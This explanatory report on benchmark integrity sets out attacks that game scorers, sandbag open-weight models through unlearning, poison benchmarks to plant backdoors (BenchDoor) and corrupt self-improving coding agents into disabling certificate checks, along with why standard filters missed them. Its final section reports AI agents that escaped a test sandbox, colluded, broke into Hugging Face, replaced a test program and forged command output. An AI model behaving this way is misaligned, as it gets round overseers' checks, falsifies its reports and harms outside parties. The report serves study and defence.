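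Scoring code can be so weak that a cheat does not need to change it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an AI tool called BenchJack that looks for ways to get a high score without doing the work. The Berkeley team ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, covering tasks such as fixing software, browsing the web and operating a desktop computer. BenchJack had to run each test the official way, using only the information and actions available to a model under evaluation. It still reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task, and reported 219 separate flaws.

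The most damaging flaws came from not isolating the agent from the scorer. Some benchmarks ran both in the same environment, so the agent could interfere with the scoring. Others relied on test results the agent could overwrite, or left the reference answers where the agent could read them. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark.

Patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had safer designs to begin with, and three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10 per cent on all of them and to zero on two. Where the agent and the scorer shared an environment, BenchJack could usually get around the patch, and the benchmark needed a new design.

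Wang and colleagues attribute the flaws to designers who had not planned for cheating, and do not accuse anyone of planting them. Their results still matter for insider attacks because a deliberate flaw would look like the accidental ones. A benchmark's author could leave a flaw in place, tell a single developer about it, and later claim it was an oversight.

### Making a strong model look weak

An insider can also alter the model instead of the answer key or scoring code, so that it does badly on benchmarks and recovers later. This is possible with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and train further. Someone might do this to get a capable model past a safety threshold or an export rule. Independent testers would all download the same altered file, so their low scores would agree.

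*Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack*, a 2026 simulation study, tests several ways of doing this. One is to fine-tune the model on requests paired with replies to other requests, so that it gets worse at following instructions. Another is unlearning, a family of methods that developers normally use to remove unwanted knowledge. One such method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step on chosen examples. An attacker doesn't have to target each benchmark separately, because unlearning a single stand-in dataset can lower scores on many.

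Across 15 models and 6 benchmarks, a brief round of ordinary fine-tuning brought the altered models back to between 64 and 142 per cent of their original performance. A model that first scored 50 per cent would end up scoring between 32 and 71 per cent. The low end is a weak recovery, since guessing earns 25 per cent on a four-option test. Results above 100 per cent are probably due to the fine-tuning, which can teach a model skills it lacked before the attack.

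In this attack, further training brings the hidden ability back, whereas the backdoors in earlier sections rely on a word or symbol in the input. This works because unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers unlearn particular training examples, which reduced their accuracy on those examples to about 50 per cent. Fine-tuning on the remaining data, without the forgotten examples, raised it to nearly 100 per cent.

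Unlearned knowledge can return in language models too, and fine-tuning on a few apparently unrelated examples can be enough to restore it. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models, so a customer could restore the missing ability without knowing that anyone had suppressed it.

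## Can a poisoned benchmark corrupt the models built to pass it?

Altering an answer key misleads people about a model without changing it, but a poisoned benchmark can also change the model, because developers train on data that raises their scores. In experiments, small language models gained a backdoor and a better benchmark score from the same data, and coding agents that rewrite themselves began to produce insecure software.

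### Why developers adopt data that raises scores

Developers cannot read every dataset, so they usually choose between them by training a model on each one and comparing the scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one such test. The team took a partly trained model and continued its training on 5 billion tokens of the new data mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. They then usually compared it with a copy trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They tested 25 sources of mathematical text and kept five. From one outside collection, Nemotron, they kept one part and dropped four others that did worse than ordinary text.

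Some of the data came from the benchmarks. The MATH benchmark includes 7,500 practice problems, and the team generated 100 similar problems from each. Training on the new problems raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. If someone had poisoned the practice problems, the poison could have spread to many of the 750,000 new ones.

A benchmark can also affect training even when nobody trains on its questions. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple picked web pages for training by how closely they resembled benchmark examples. Their models matched the scores of models trained on pages chosen by a strong existing method, using about half as much computing power. Whoever writes the examples therefore has some influence over which pages the model learns from.

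These methods are sensible if the suppliers are honest. But a higher score doesn't measure how a model behaves on inputs the benchmark leaves out, and those inputs can trigger a backdoor.

### Five ways to deliver the poison

Wu and colleagues designed a family of attacks, called BenchDoor, around this incentive. An ordinary backdoor attack only has to leave the model's normal performance intact. BenchDoor has to improve it, so that developers have a reason to use the data. The attack succeeds if it meets two conditions:

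Δ_bench = Score(*M*_FT, *B*) − Score(*M*_base, *B*) > 0

ASR(*M*_FT, *T*) is high

Here *B* is the released benchmark, and the other symbols mean the same as in the first section. The first condition requires a higher benchmark score after training, and the second requires a working backdoor.

The experiments covered five scenarios, which differ in what the attacker controls and what the developer trains on. Each range in the table covers three tasks and two models, so the table summarises 30 configurations.

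| Scenario | What the attacker controls | What the developer trains on | Gain in benchmark score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Training set | That training set | 2.3 to 37.3 points | 91.7 to 100% |
| Direct reuse | Test set | The test questions and answers | 19.4 to 53.2 points | 87.3 to 100% |
| Rewriting | Test set | Paraphrases of the test questions | 19.2 to 42.8 points | 94.3 to 100% |
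| Rewriting and filtering | Test set | Paraphrases, with near-copies of test questions removed | 17.5 to 42.1 points | 90.3 to 100% |
| Joint control | Training set and test set | The training set | 14.8 to 46.8 points | 82.3 to 100% |

Two of the tasks were the ones from the first section. One was sorting posts by sentiment, with AI as the trigger topic and a poison rate of 10 per cent. The other was answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with unusual option labels as the trigger and a poison rate of 5 per cent. The third task used FalseReject, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Its backdoor made the model refuse people who asked for help with preventing self-harm or reducing the risk of an overdose, and the poison rate was 2 per cent. The models were Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion.

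The gains in the table are not equally meaningful. In the first scenario, the benchmark is sound and the clean training examples make the model better at it. In the next three, the developer trains on the test or a reworded copy, which would inflate the score even without an attack. Training directly on the test raised Qwen's MMLU score from 59 to 99 per cent.

An attacker who controls both the training data and the benchmark can make their own data look better than anyone else's. For MMLU, Wu and colleagues wrote four equivalent versions of the instruction to the model and used each one for a different position of the correct answer. A model trained on the attacker's data could learn this code and pick the right option without understanding the question. Qwen scored 99.2 per cent with this method. A developer would probably be suspicious of such a high score from such a small model, and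 a second benchmark would expose it. An attacker might avoid this by putting the code in only some of the questions, but the experiments used it in all of them.

### One result step by step

The smallest gain came from Qwen on MMLU in the first scenario. The developer has 20,000 practice questions, and the attacker has poisoned 1,000 of them. In the poisoned questions, the option labels read "(A)" instead of "A.", and the marked answer is always option A, although another option is correct.

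Training on this set raises the model's accuracy on 5,000 unaltered questions from 61.32 to 63.60 per cent, a gain of 114 correct answers. The developer sees a modest improvement and keeps the data. On 500 further questions with the labels in brackets, the model chooses option A 479 times (95.8 per cent), even though A is never correct. An unpoisoned model of the same accuracy, with its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, would choose A about 60 times.

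Wu and colleagues measured gains on MMLU and the sentiment task against the model before any fine-tuning, so a clean version of the same data might have raised the scores as much or more. In the first scenario, higher poison rates brought smaller gains on all three tasks, so a developer who could compare the poisoned set with an otherwise equivalent clean one would tend to pick the clean one. The attack is more promising for a supplier whose dataset has no close rival.

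The main tests also used more poison than some of the attacks needed. When Wu and colleagues tried lower rates on Qwen, attacks on the sentiment task succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned posts among 10,000, both with poisoned training data and with joint control. Attacks through the test set succeeded less than 8 per cent of the time on that task, even at twice the poison rate. The researchers suggest that the smaller test set contained too narrow a range of posts about AI for the model to generalise from.

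### Triggers that survive paraphrasing

Wu and colleagues tested whether rewriting the test questions would destroy the trigger. They used four triggers: the bracketed option labels, the topic of AI, rare strings of characters, and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. All four worked when the developer trained directly on the test questions, with success rates from 86 to 99 per cent. The researchers then had three commercial language models paraphrase the questions.

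The brackets survived in every paraphrase and the AI topic in at least 99.58 per cent of them. The rare strings disappeared, and the zero-width characters survived in at most 0.8 per cent. A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so a question about AI stays about AI, and the models also kept the layout of the options. A paraphraser can drop a meaningless string without changing the question. After training on the paraphrases, the bracket and AI-topic triggers each worked more than 99 per cent of the time.

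Removing near-copies of the test questions made almost no difference. The filter discarded any paraphrase that shared too many words in the same order with an original question. Developers use such filters to keep test questions out of training data, but a poisoned example passes as easily as a clean one if its wording is different enough.

### Why two standard filters failed

Both filters that Wu and colleagues tested rely on poisoned examples looking odd. The first measures the perplexity of each input and flags the most unpredictable text, which works against triggers made of random characters. Here, the poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones, with a median perplexity of 59 on the sentiment task, compared with 233 for the clean posts. The clean posts were real tweets, while a language model had probably written the poisoned ones, which were about AI. With false alarms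 limited to 5 per cent, the filter caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned MMLU questions and none of the poison in the other two tasks.

The second filter trains a model on the suspect data and flags the examples whose answers still have a high loss. This works well when the poison contradicts what the model has learned from the clean data. In the test, however, the poisoned answers followed a very simple rule, such as "negative" for every post about AI, and the model learned it faster than the real task. Guessing would rate a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one half the time, but the filter did so 2.9 per cent of the time for MMLU and practically never for the other tasks.

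The filter failed so consistently that reversing it, by flagging the examples with the lowest loss, would have separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly in this experiment. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this reversal may help. But the defender would have to know in advance which direction to use, and an attacker who expected the reversal could make the poisoned answers less uniform.

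### Weaker results with preference training

The attack was much less effective through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Wu and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the pairs of replies so that the preferred reply to a message about AI expressed a negative opinion of the technology. Afterwards, 30 per cent of the replies from a model with 2.8 billion parameters to new messages about AI included unsolicited negative opinions of it, up from 1 per cent. For a second model, with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 7 per cent. Both models scored higher on the benchmark.

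The models had learned the preference. In nearly 99 per cent or more of the poisoned pairs, they gave the hostile reply a higher probability than the neutral one. But this method rewards only an increase in the hostile reply's probability relative to the neutral one's. Suppose the hostile reply starts with a probability of one in a billion and the neutral one with one in a million. Training can reverse the order by cutting the neutral reply's probability to one in ten billion, and the model will still almost never write the hostile one.

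This resistance may not extend to other backdoors, because Pathmanathan and colleagues succeeded through DPO with a much lower poison rate.

The 30 main results also come from one run each, so they do not show how much chance affects them. They do not show whether a real developer would adopt the data either, because a company might care more about the supplier's reputation or the price than about a gain of two points.

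### Thompson's compiler

BenchDoor changes a model's weights, but a poisoned benchmark can also corrupt an AI system with fixed weights if the system rewrites its own instructions or tools. This attack has a famous predecessor in ordinary software.

A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into machine code that a computer can run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to hide a backdoor in one. The paper is the published version of the lecture he gave in October 1983 on receiving the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He built the backdoor from three ideas:

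1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra material.
2. A compiler can keep knowledge that has vanished from its source. To teach a compiler that the symbol "\v" means a vertical tab, a programmer writes the tab's numerical code, 11, into the source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", because the compiled program already knows the number.
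3. A compiler can recognise particular programs and alter them as it translates them.

When Thompson's compiler compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret password that opened any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second change. When the compiler compiled its own source code, it inserted both changes. He could then delete the malicious lines from the source, and a compiler rebuilt from it would still contain the backdoor.

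Thompson concluded that nobody can trust a program unless they wrote all of it themselves, and added that software from firms with people like him on the staff deserved particular suspicion. He had carried out the attack as an insider. According to research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), he had written the code, 99 lines and a short script, by June 1975, and got another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler. The group realised something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

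### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tried a similar attack on three experimental coding agents. Each agent combines a fixed language model with instructions and tools. It attempts a set of benchmark tasks, looks at its failures, changes its instructions or tools, and tries again. The attacker controls only the benchmark.

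Each task in their main benchmark was to write a short program that fetches data from a website over a secure connection. Such a program normally checks the site's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. In the poisoned benchmark, the test servers had certificates that nobody had vouched for. A program that checked the certificates rejected them and failed, so the only way to pass was to turn the check off, though the tests never explicitly called for insecure code. Turning off the check can be reasonable on a company's internal network, but on the open internet it lets an attacker intercept the connection.

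After a few rounds of self-improvement, Roesner and Kohno gave the agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, involving public websites with valid certificates. The table shows how many of the 30 programs turned off the certificate check. Where there were two runs, both gave the same result.

| Agent | Language model | Changes by the researchers | Runs | Unsafe programs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
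| Darwin Gödel Machine | Qwen3.5-397B | Rewrote its self-improvement prompt | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | gpt-oss-120b | The same | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same | 2 | 0 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | Qwen3.5-397B | None | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 1 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed a leak of the answers | 2 | 30 of 30 |

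Agents that improved themselves on a clean version of the benchmark wrote no unsafe programs.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was not vulnerable in its original form. Its designers had instructed it to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks so that it wouldn't specialise in the benchmark, and this also blocked the poison. The researchers had to replace that guidance with encouragement to build tools that produce reusable code. A real attacker could not have done this, so the first row shows only what a less cautious design would have allowed.

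The other two agents needed no such help. SICA even had a review committee of three AI judges, which approved the unsafe instructions. In the run with Sonnet, the agent described the behaviour as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a milder rule, but the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the unsafe rule stayed. The leak in Hyperagents was a separate problem. Sonnet found the hidden tests and reference solutions in the project's saved history before the researchers closed the leak.

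The successfully poisoned agents also turned off the certificate check in programs that did not resemble the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno asked them for functions such as installing a software package or downloading a user's picture, where the secure connection was only a detail. When the task gave only the web address, 10 to 15 of the 15 programs turned off the check, depending on the agent.

Other flaws were harder to spread. A benchmark that rewarded skipping the signature check on login tokens led the three agents to produce unsafe code in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 programs. A benchmark that required a hidden command for exporting every record in a database mostly failed. Only one run, on the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, carried the command over to new tasks, where it appeared in 12 of 30 programs. The attack seems to work best with a shortcut that the language model already knows but normally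 avoids, and that does no visible harm on ordinary tasks.

### Removing the unsafe habit

Further improvement on a clean benchmark did not fix the poisoned agents. Roesner and Kohno took one poisoned version of each agent and let it continue improving on the benchmark version with valid certificates. The agents still turned off the certificate check in 28, 30 and 30 of 30 programs. A program without the check works on a site with a valid certificate, so the agents had no failures to correct. The results were hardly any better after using a general security benchmark to which the researchers had added a certificate task. The agents still turned off the check in 27, 30 and 30 programs.

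Only a benchmark built with knowledge of the original poison had much effect. It penalised the missing check on tasks that closely matched the poisoned ones. The number of unsafe programs fell to 8 of 30 for the modified Darwin Gödel Machine and to none for the others. Hyperagents deleted the unsafe instruction, SICA kept a weaker version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool alongside the unsafe one.

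The researchers also added a security reviewer to SICA's committee and told it to veto dangerous changes. In the first round, the reviewer accepted the unsafe rule, reasoning that it applied only to test environments, and half the programs on new tasks were unsafe. In the second round, the reviewer insisted on trying a proper check first, and all the programs were safe. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that ignores benchmark scores, since the pressure to score well had influenced the reviewer too. They also suggest scoring agents on a trusted internal security benchmark alongside any outside one.

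*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a stronger remedy for compilers. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect contains nothing that is not in its source. The test depends on a compiler producing the same output every time, which self-improving agents do not do. The two runs of Hyperagents, for example, produced differently worded instructions.

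The agents are also easier to inspect than Thompson's backdoor, which existed only in machine code. The poisoned instructions in SICA and Hyperagents are in plain English, so an engineer who read them could see the instruction to turn off certificate checks.

### Would it work at a frontier laboratory?

The BenchDoor figures probably overstate what would happen at a leading AI company. Wu and colleagues tested each model immediately after training it on the poisoned data, whereas a company would mix that data with many other sources and continue training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such later training on coding models of three sizes. The backdoor worked every time at first, but on 7 to 20 per cent of triggered inputs after fine-tuning on clean data. Reinforcement learning, in which a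 model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, then left the rate almost unchanged.

When an attacker prepared the two largest of these models to withstand clean training, the attack still had success rates of 76 and 36 per cent at the end of that training. This method requires control of the model, which a benchmark author does not have.

Reinforcement learning can also revive a backdoor that seems to have failed. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to send questions to an attacker's server. After fine-tuning, the models did so at most 0.2 per cent of the time. But the server returned correct answers, so the rare attempts that used it scored higher, and clean reinforcement learning made them common.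 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, eventually contacted the server on about 98 per cent of its training questions and 13 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

In another version, the trigger was a standard instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Haiku contacted the server on about 73 per cent of unfamiliar questions with the instruction and 7 per cent of those without it. A benchmark author chooses such instructions and could match them to a trigger in the training data.

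This is the strongest evidence that the incentive could work against a frontier developer, but the attack requires the model to have internet access during training and the fine-tuning questions to partly resemble those used later. With a poison rate of 2 per cent, the version without a trigger failed on the open model Qwen3-8B. Lai and colleagues also had the server send the models instructions to repeat an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B learned to recommend the brand even when it did not contact the server, while Haiku identified the request as advertising and refused.

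The results on self-improving agents apply most directly to a company that lets an agent rewrite itself against an outside benchmark without anyone reading the changes. Roesner and Kohno note that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already writes much of its own next version, but people review the code. Every task in their main benchmark rewarded the same flaw, and they leave open whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of clean ones would have the same effect. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, and newer models may be more resistant. The poisoning worked on Sonnet 4.5 in two agents and failed in a third, which suggests that the agent's design matters as much as the model.

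The most plausible of these routes at a large laboratory is the first BenchDoor scenario, in which a trusted supplier delivers training data that actually improves the model. Joint control is the least plausible, because a large laboratory runs many benchmarks and would notice a model that excelled at only one.

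## Have benchmark insiders cheated in practice?

Yes, but in the known cases people either got answers they were not supposed to have or chose which results to publish. There is no well-known case of a person secretly altering a benchmark's answer key. That absence is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a false answer can pass for an honest mistake. The closest case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing replaced a stored copy of part of their own test.

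### Seeing the answers

The clearest case of cheating happened on Kaggle, a Google-owned website that runs machine-learning competitions. PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet-adoption site, offered prizes there for programs that could predict from a pet's listing how quickly someone would adopt it. A team of three called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize in 2019. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had obtained the hidden test answers, probably by copying data from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and concealed them in its program.

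The program used a stolen answer for about one pet in ten and made a real prediction for the others, so that the score would look believable. The team spread the code that decoded the answers over many small functions with dull names such as "get_dict", and nobody noticed for nine months. Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had finished sixth, found the answers while helping PetFinder.my use the winning programs on its website. He calculated that without them the team would have scored about 0.43 and finished about 100th.

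Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which doesn't fit the rest of its account. Correct answers for a tenth of the pets would remove about a tenth of the errors, raising a score of 0.43 to just under 0.5.

In January 2020 Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, a top-ranked competitor whom it considered mainly responsible. Pleskov apologised, promised to return the prize money and lost his job at the software company H2O.ai. He said he had cheated to earn Kaggle ranking points. Contestants like him are insiders only in a loose sense, because they are allowed to submit programs for scoring but not to see the answers.

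OpenAI had a right to the answers to FrontierMath, a maths benchmark in which Epoch AI later found many errors. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. OpenAI's role became public on 20 December, the day it announced a record score for its o3 model. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions.

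Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. OpenAI could therefore study questions that its rivals had never seen.

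Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused this access. Epoch AI relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Epoch AI also referred to a holdout set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, but bruce, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the set did not exist yet. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the wider criticism on X, writing that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it had fixed o3's training data and had not used them to guide the model's development.

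Epoch AI planned a holdout set of 50 problems. If a model did much better on the other 250, that would suggest it had benefited from the solutions. But for a model that can honestly solve a quarter of the problems, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is:

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 0.067

The standard error of the gap is 6.7 percentage points, so the gap would have to reach about 13 points to pass the usual two-standard-error test. A holdout set of this size would expose a model that had memorised the answers, but could easily miss one with a modest unfair advantage. OpenAI would also receive the wording of the 50 problems, and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

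### Choosing which results count

A team can also learn about hidden answers by submitting many entries and comparing the scores. The organisers of the annual ImageNet challenge ran a server that scored entries against a hidden key, and they allowed two entries a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 entries between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. More than 40 of those entries came within five days in March. In May the team announced an error rate of 4.58 per cent, compared with Google's 4.8 per cent in February.

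ImageNet's organisers said Baidu's team could gain in two ways, by picking the best of many nearly identical versions and by using the scores to decide which methods to develop further. The first advantage was probably small. The test had 100,000 images, so an error rate of 4.58 per cent has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If 200 entries were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, the luckiest would beat the average by about 2.75 standard errors, or 0.18 points, which is less than Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. Baidu's entries must also have shared many mistakes, which makes the likely gain from luck smaller. The second advantage is harder to bound, because each choice of method builds on earlier ones.

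Ren Wu, the scientist in charge, apologised for a mistake but denied cheating. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) reports his defence that the limit applied to each person. The paper had five authors, so by his count they could have submitted about 260 entries. Even on this reading, their limit was 10 entries a week, and Wu admitted that they had exceeded it twice. Baidu dismissed a team leader after its inquiry found that he had told junior engineers to break the limit. The organisers asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for 12 months.

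Ten years later, Meta faced a similar dispute over LMArena, a website since renamed Arena. Visitors to the site ask a question, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These votes, rather than an answer key, determine each model's rating. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high LMArena rating for one of them, Maverick. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, researchers then learned from a note in Meta's documentation that the company had entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which it had tuned for conversation and not released.

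Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that when LMArena later tested the released version, it ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The votes for the experimental model were sound, because people really had preferred its replies, but using them to promote a different model was misleading. At ByteDance, Tian's former colleagues accuse him of a more blatant substitution, in which another developer's model produced the pictures.

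Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that LMArena did not forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on benchmark tests. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection and changed its rules.

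Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, told the Financial Times in January 2026, after leaving the company, that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the substitution was not limited to LMArena. LeCun's position gives his remark weight, but it was a brief comment in an interview, and he did not fully specify which models the team had used.

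*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study that came out later in April 2025, identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on the site before the Llama 4 release, so Meta had more versions to choose from than the public knew. A handful of companies could test this way and withdraw any score they disliked.

If a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the best rating will on average be about 20 points too high by luck. LMArena replied that it publishes a rating only for the model a company releases. The Decoder reports that LMArena also disputed that testing many versions automatically gives an advantage. In a longer response, LMArena argued that the bias soon disappears because people keep voting after the release.

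This is a good answer to the problem of luck. If the first 2,000 votes put a model 20 points too high and 18,000 fresh votes follow, the combined rating will be only about 2 points too high. But LMArena had counted votes from private testing towards the 2,000 it required before listing a model, so a lucky model could appear with its inflated rating at launch, when publicity matters most. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

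Even with fresh votes, a company that tries 27 versions has an advantage, because it learns which style of reply voters prefer and the released model keeps that style. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply had ignored the main problem, that companies could pick their best score and keep the others secret. The study also estimated that even a limited amount of extra data from the site could improve a model's result on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, by up to 112 per cent. An increase of that size would raise a score of 20 to about 42.

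### Which of these can happen by accident?

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 44 practices that can make a model look better than it is or stop others from checking, and marks 26 of them as plausibly accidental. The table shows the closest practice to each of the cases above, though none matches exactly.

| Case | Nearest practice in the catalogue | Plausibly accidental? |
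|---|---|---|
| PetFinder | Obtaining private test answers | No |
| FrontierMath, if the critics' fears were right | Training on the test | Yes |
| Baidu | Tuning a model further after testing it | Yes |
| Llama 4 on LMArena | Making misleading claims about a model | No |
| Private testing on LMArena | Failing to report unfavourable results | No |

Developers can train a model on test questions by accident, because they collect far more web text than anyone could read and some of it contains benchmark questions. Leech and colleagues cite a test in which training Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra just once on the questions from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, raised its score from 74.4 to 89.0 per cent. Most of the FrontierMath problems were secret, so they were much less likely to get into training data this way. Someone at OpenAI with access to the files would have had to put them there, by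 mistake or on purpose.

Many researchers fit a model to a test without realising it, by testing the model, adjusting it and testing again. But Baidu's use of 30 accounts for a paper with five authors is hard to explain as an accident, and the company's inquiry found that the team leader had given instructions.

Deliberate choices can also be made openly. When Anthropic launched Claude 3, it compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4 even though the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. Leech and colleagues classify the choice of a weak rival as deliberate, but it required no secret access, and any reader who knew the models could see the omission. Google's launch of Gemini included a subtler mismatch. On one set of maths problems, Google scored Gemini's most common answer from 32 attempts, but compared it with a GPT-4 Turbo score that did not use this kind of voting. Leech and colleagues consider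 that sort of mismatch plausibly accidental.

The catalogue gives examples but does not measure how common each practice is. It has no entry for altering an answer key. The closest entry is the continued use of benchmarks that researchers know are full of errors, which requires no tampering.

### AI agents that tampered with their own test

In July 2026, AI systems cheated on a benchmark called ExploitGym while OpenAI was testing them. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

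OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a more complicated explanation. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

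METR found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they already had the equivalent of the answer key. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal solutions.

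The agents were trying to bypass a check that OpenAI had never installed. According to METR, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated.

Faults in the benchmark helped cause the cheating. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports OpenAI's finding that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. METR explains that the benchmark's creators did not intend any task to be impossible, but that it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited. An agent with an impossible task could succeed only by cheating, and the research model was unusually reluctant to give up.

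The agents did obtain some benchmark material. In an early report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face said they had accessed a set of challenge solutions in five datasets. Its detailed timeline is more cautious. In the summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the datasets' names and files only "suggest a connection" to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI's technical report, also from August, confirms that the agents downloaded private CyberGym files. None of this gave the agents what they mainly wanted. METR found that they had learned little about the scorer from Hugging Face and had not found a general way to fool it by 13 July, the end of the period METR studied.

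Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. OpenAI adds that the agents changed a private Hugging Face code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software. The agents also used a public dataset repository to store private data they had taken.

Inside OpenAI's own systems, the agents came closer to altering a test, though not an answer key. One agent replaced a stored copy of a CyberGym test program with its own version, under the trusted name. If the evaluation had loaded this copy, the agent would have controlled the program it was supposed to break into and could have completed its task. OpenAI found no evidence that anything had loaded it.

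Some agents also falsified the records of their own tests. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which the output shown for a command was false. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". All the forgeries METR noticed were small trials like this. It warns that it may have missed more skilful ones, because they would be harder to detect and AI models did much of the reading.

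METR's account is the most independent one available, but OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information. METR said the removals had not affected its conclusions. The two organisations agreed on the questions, most of which closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. METR received free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment.

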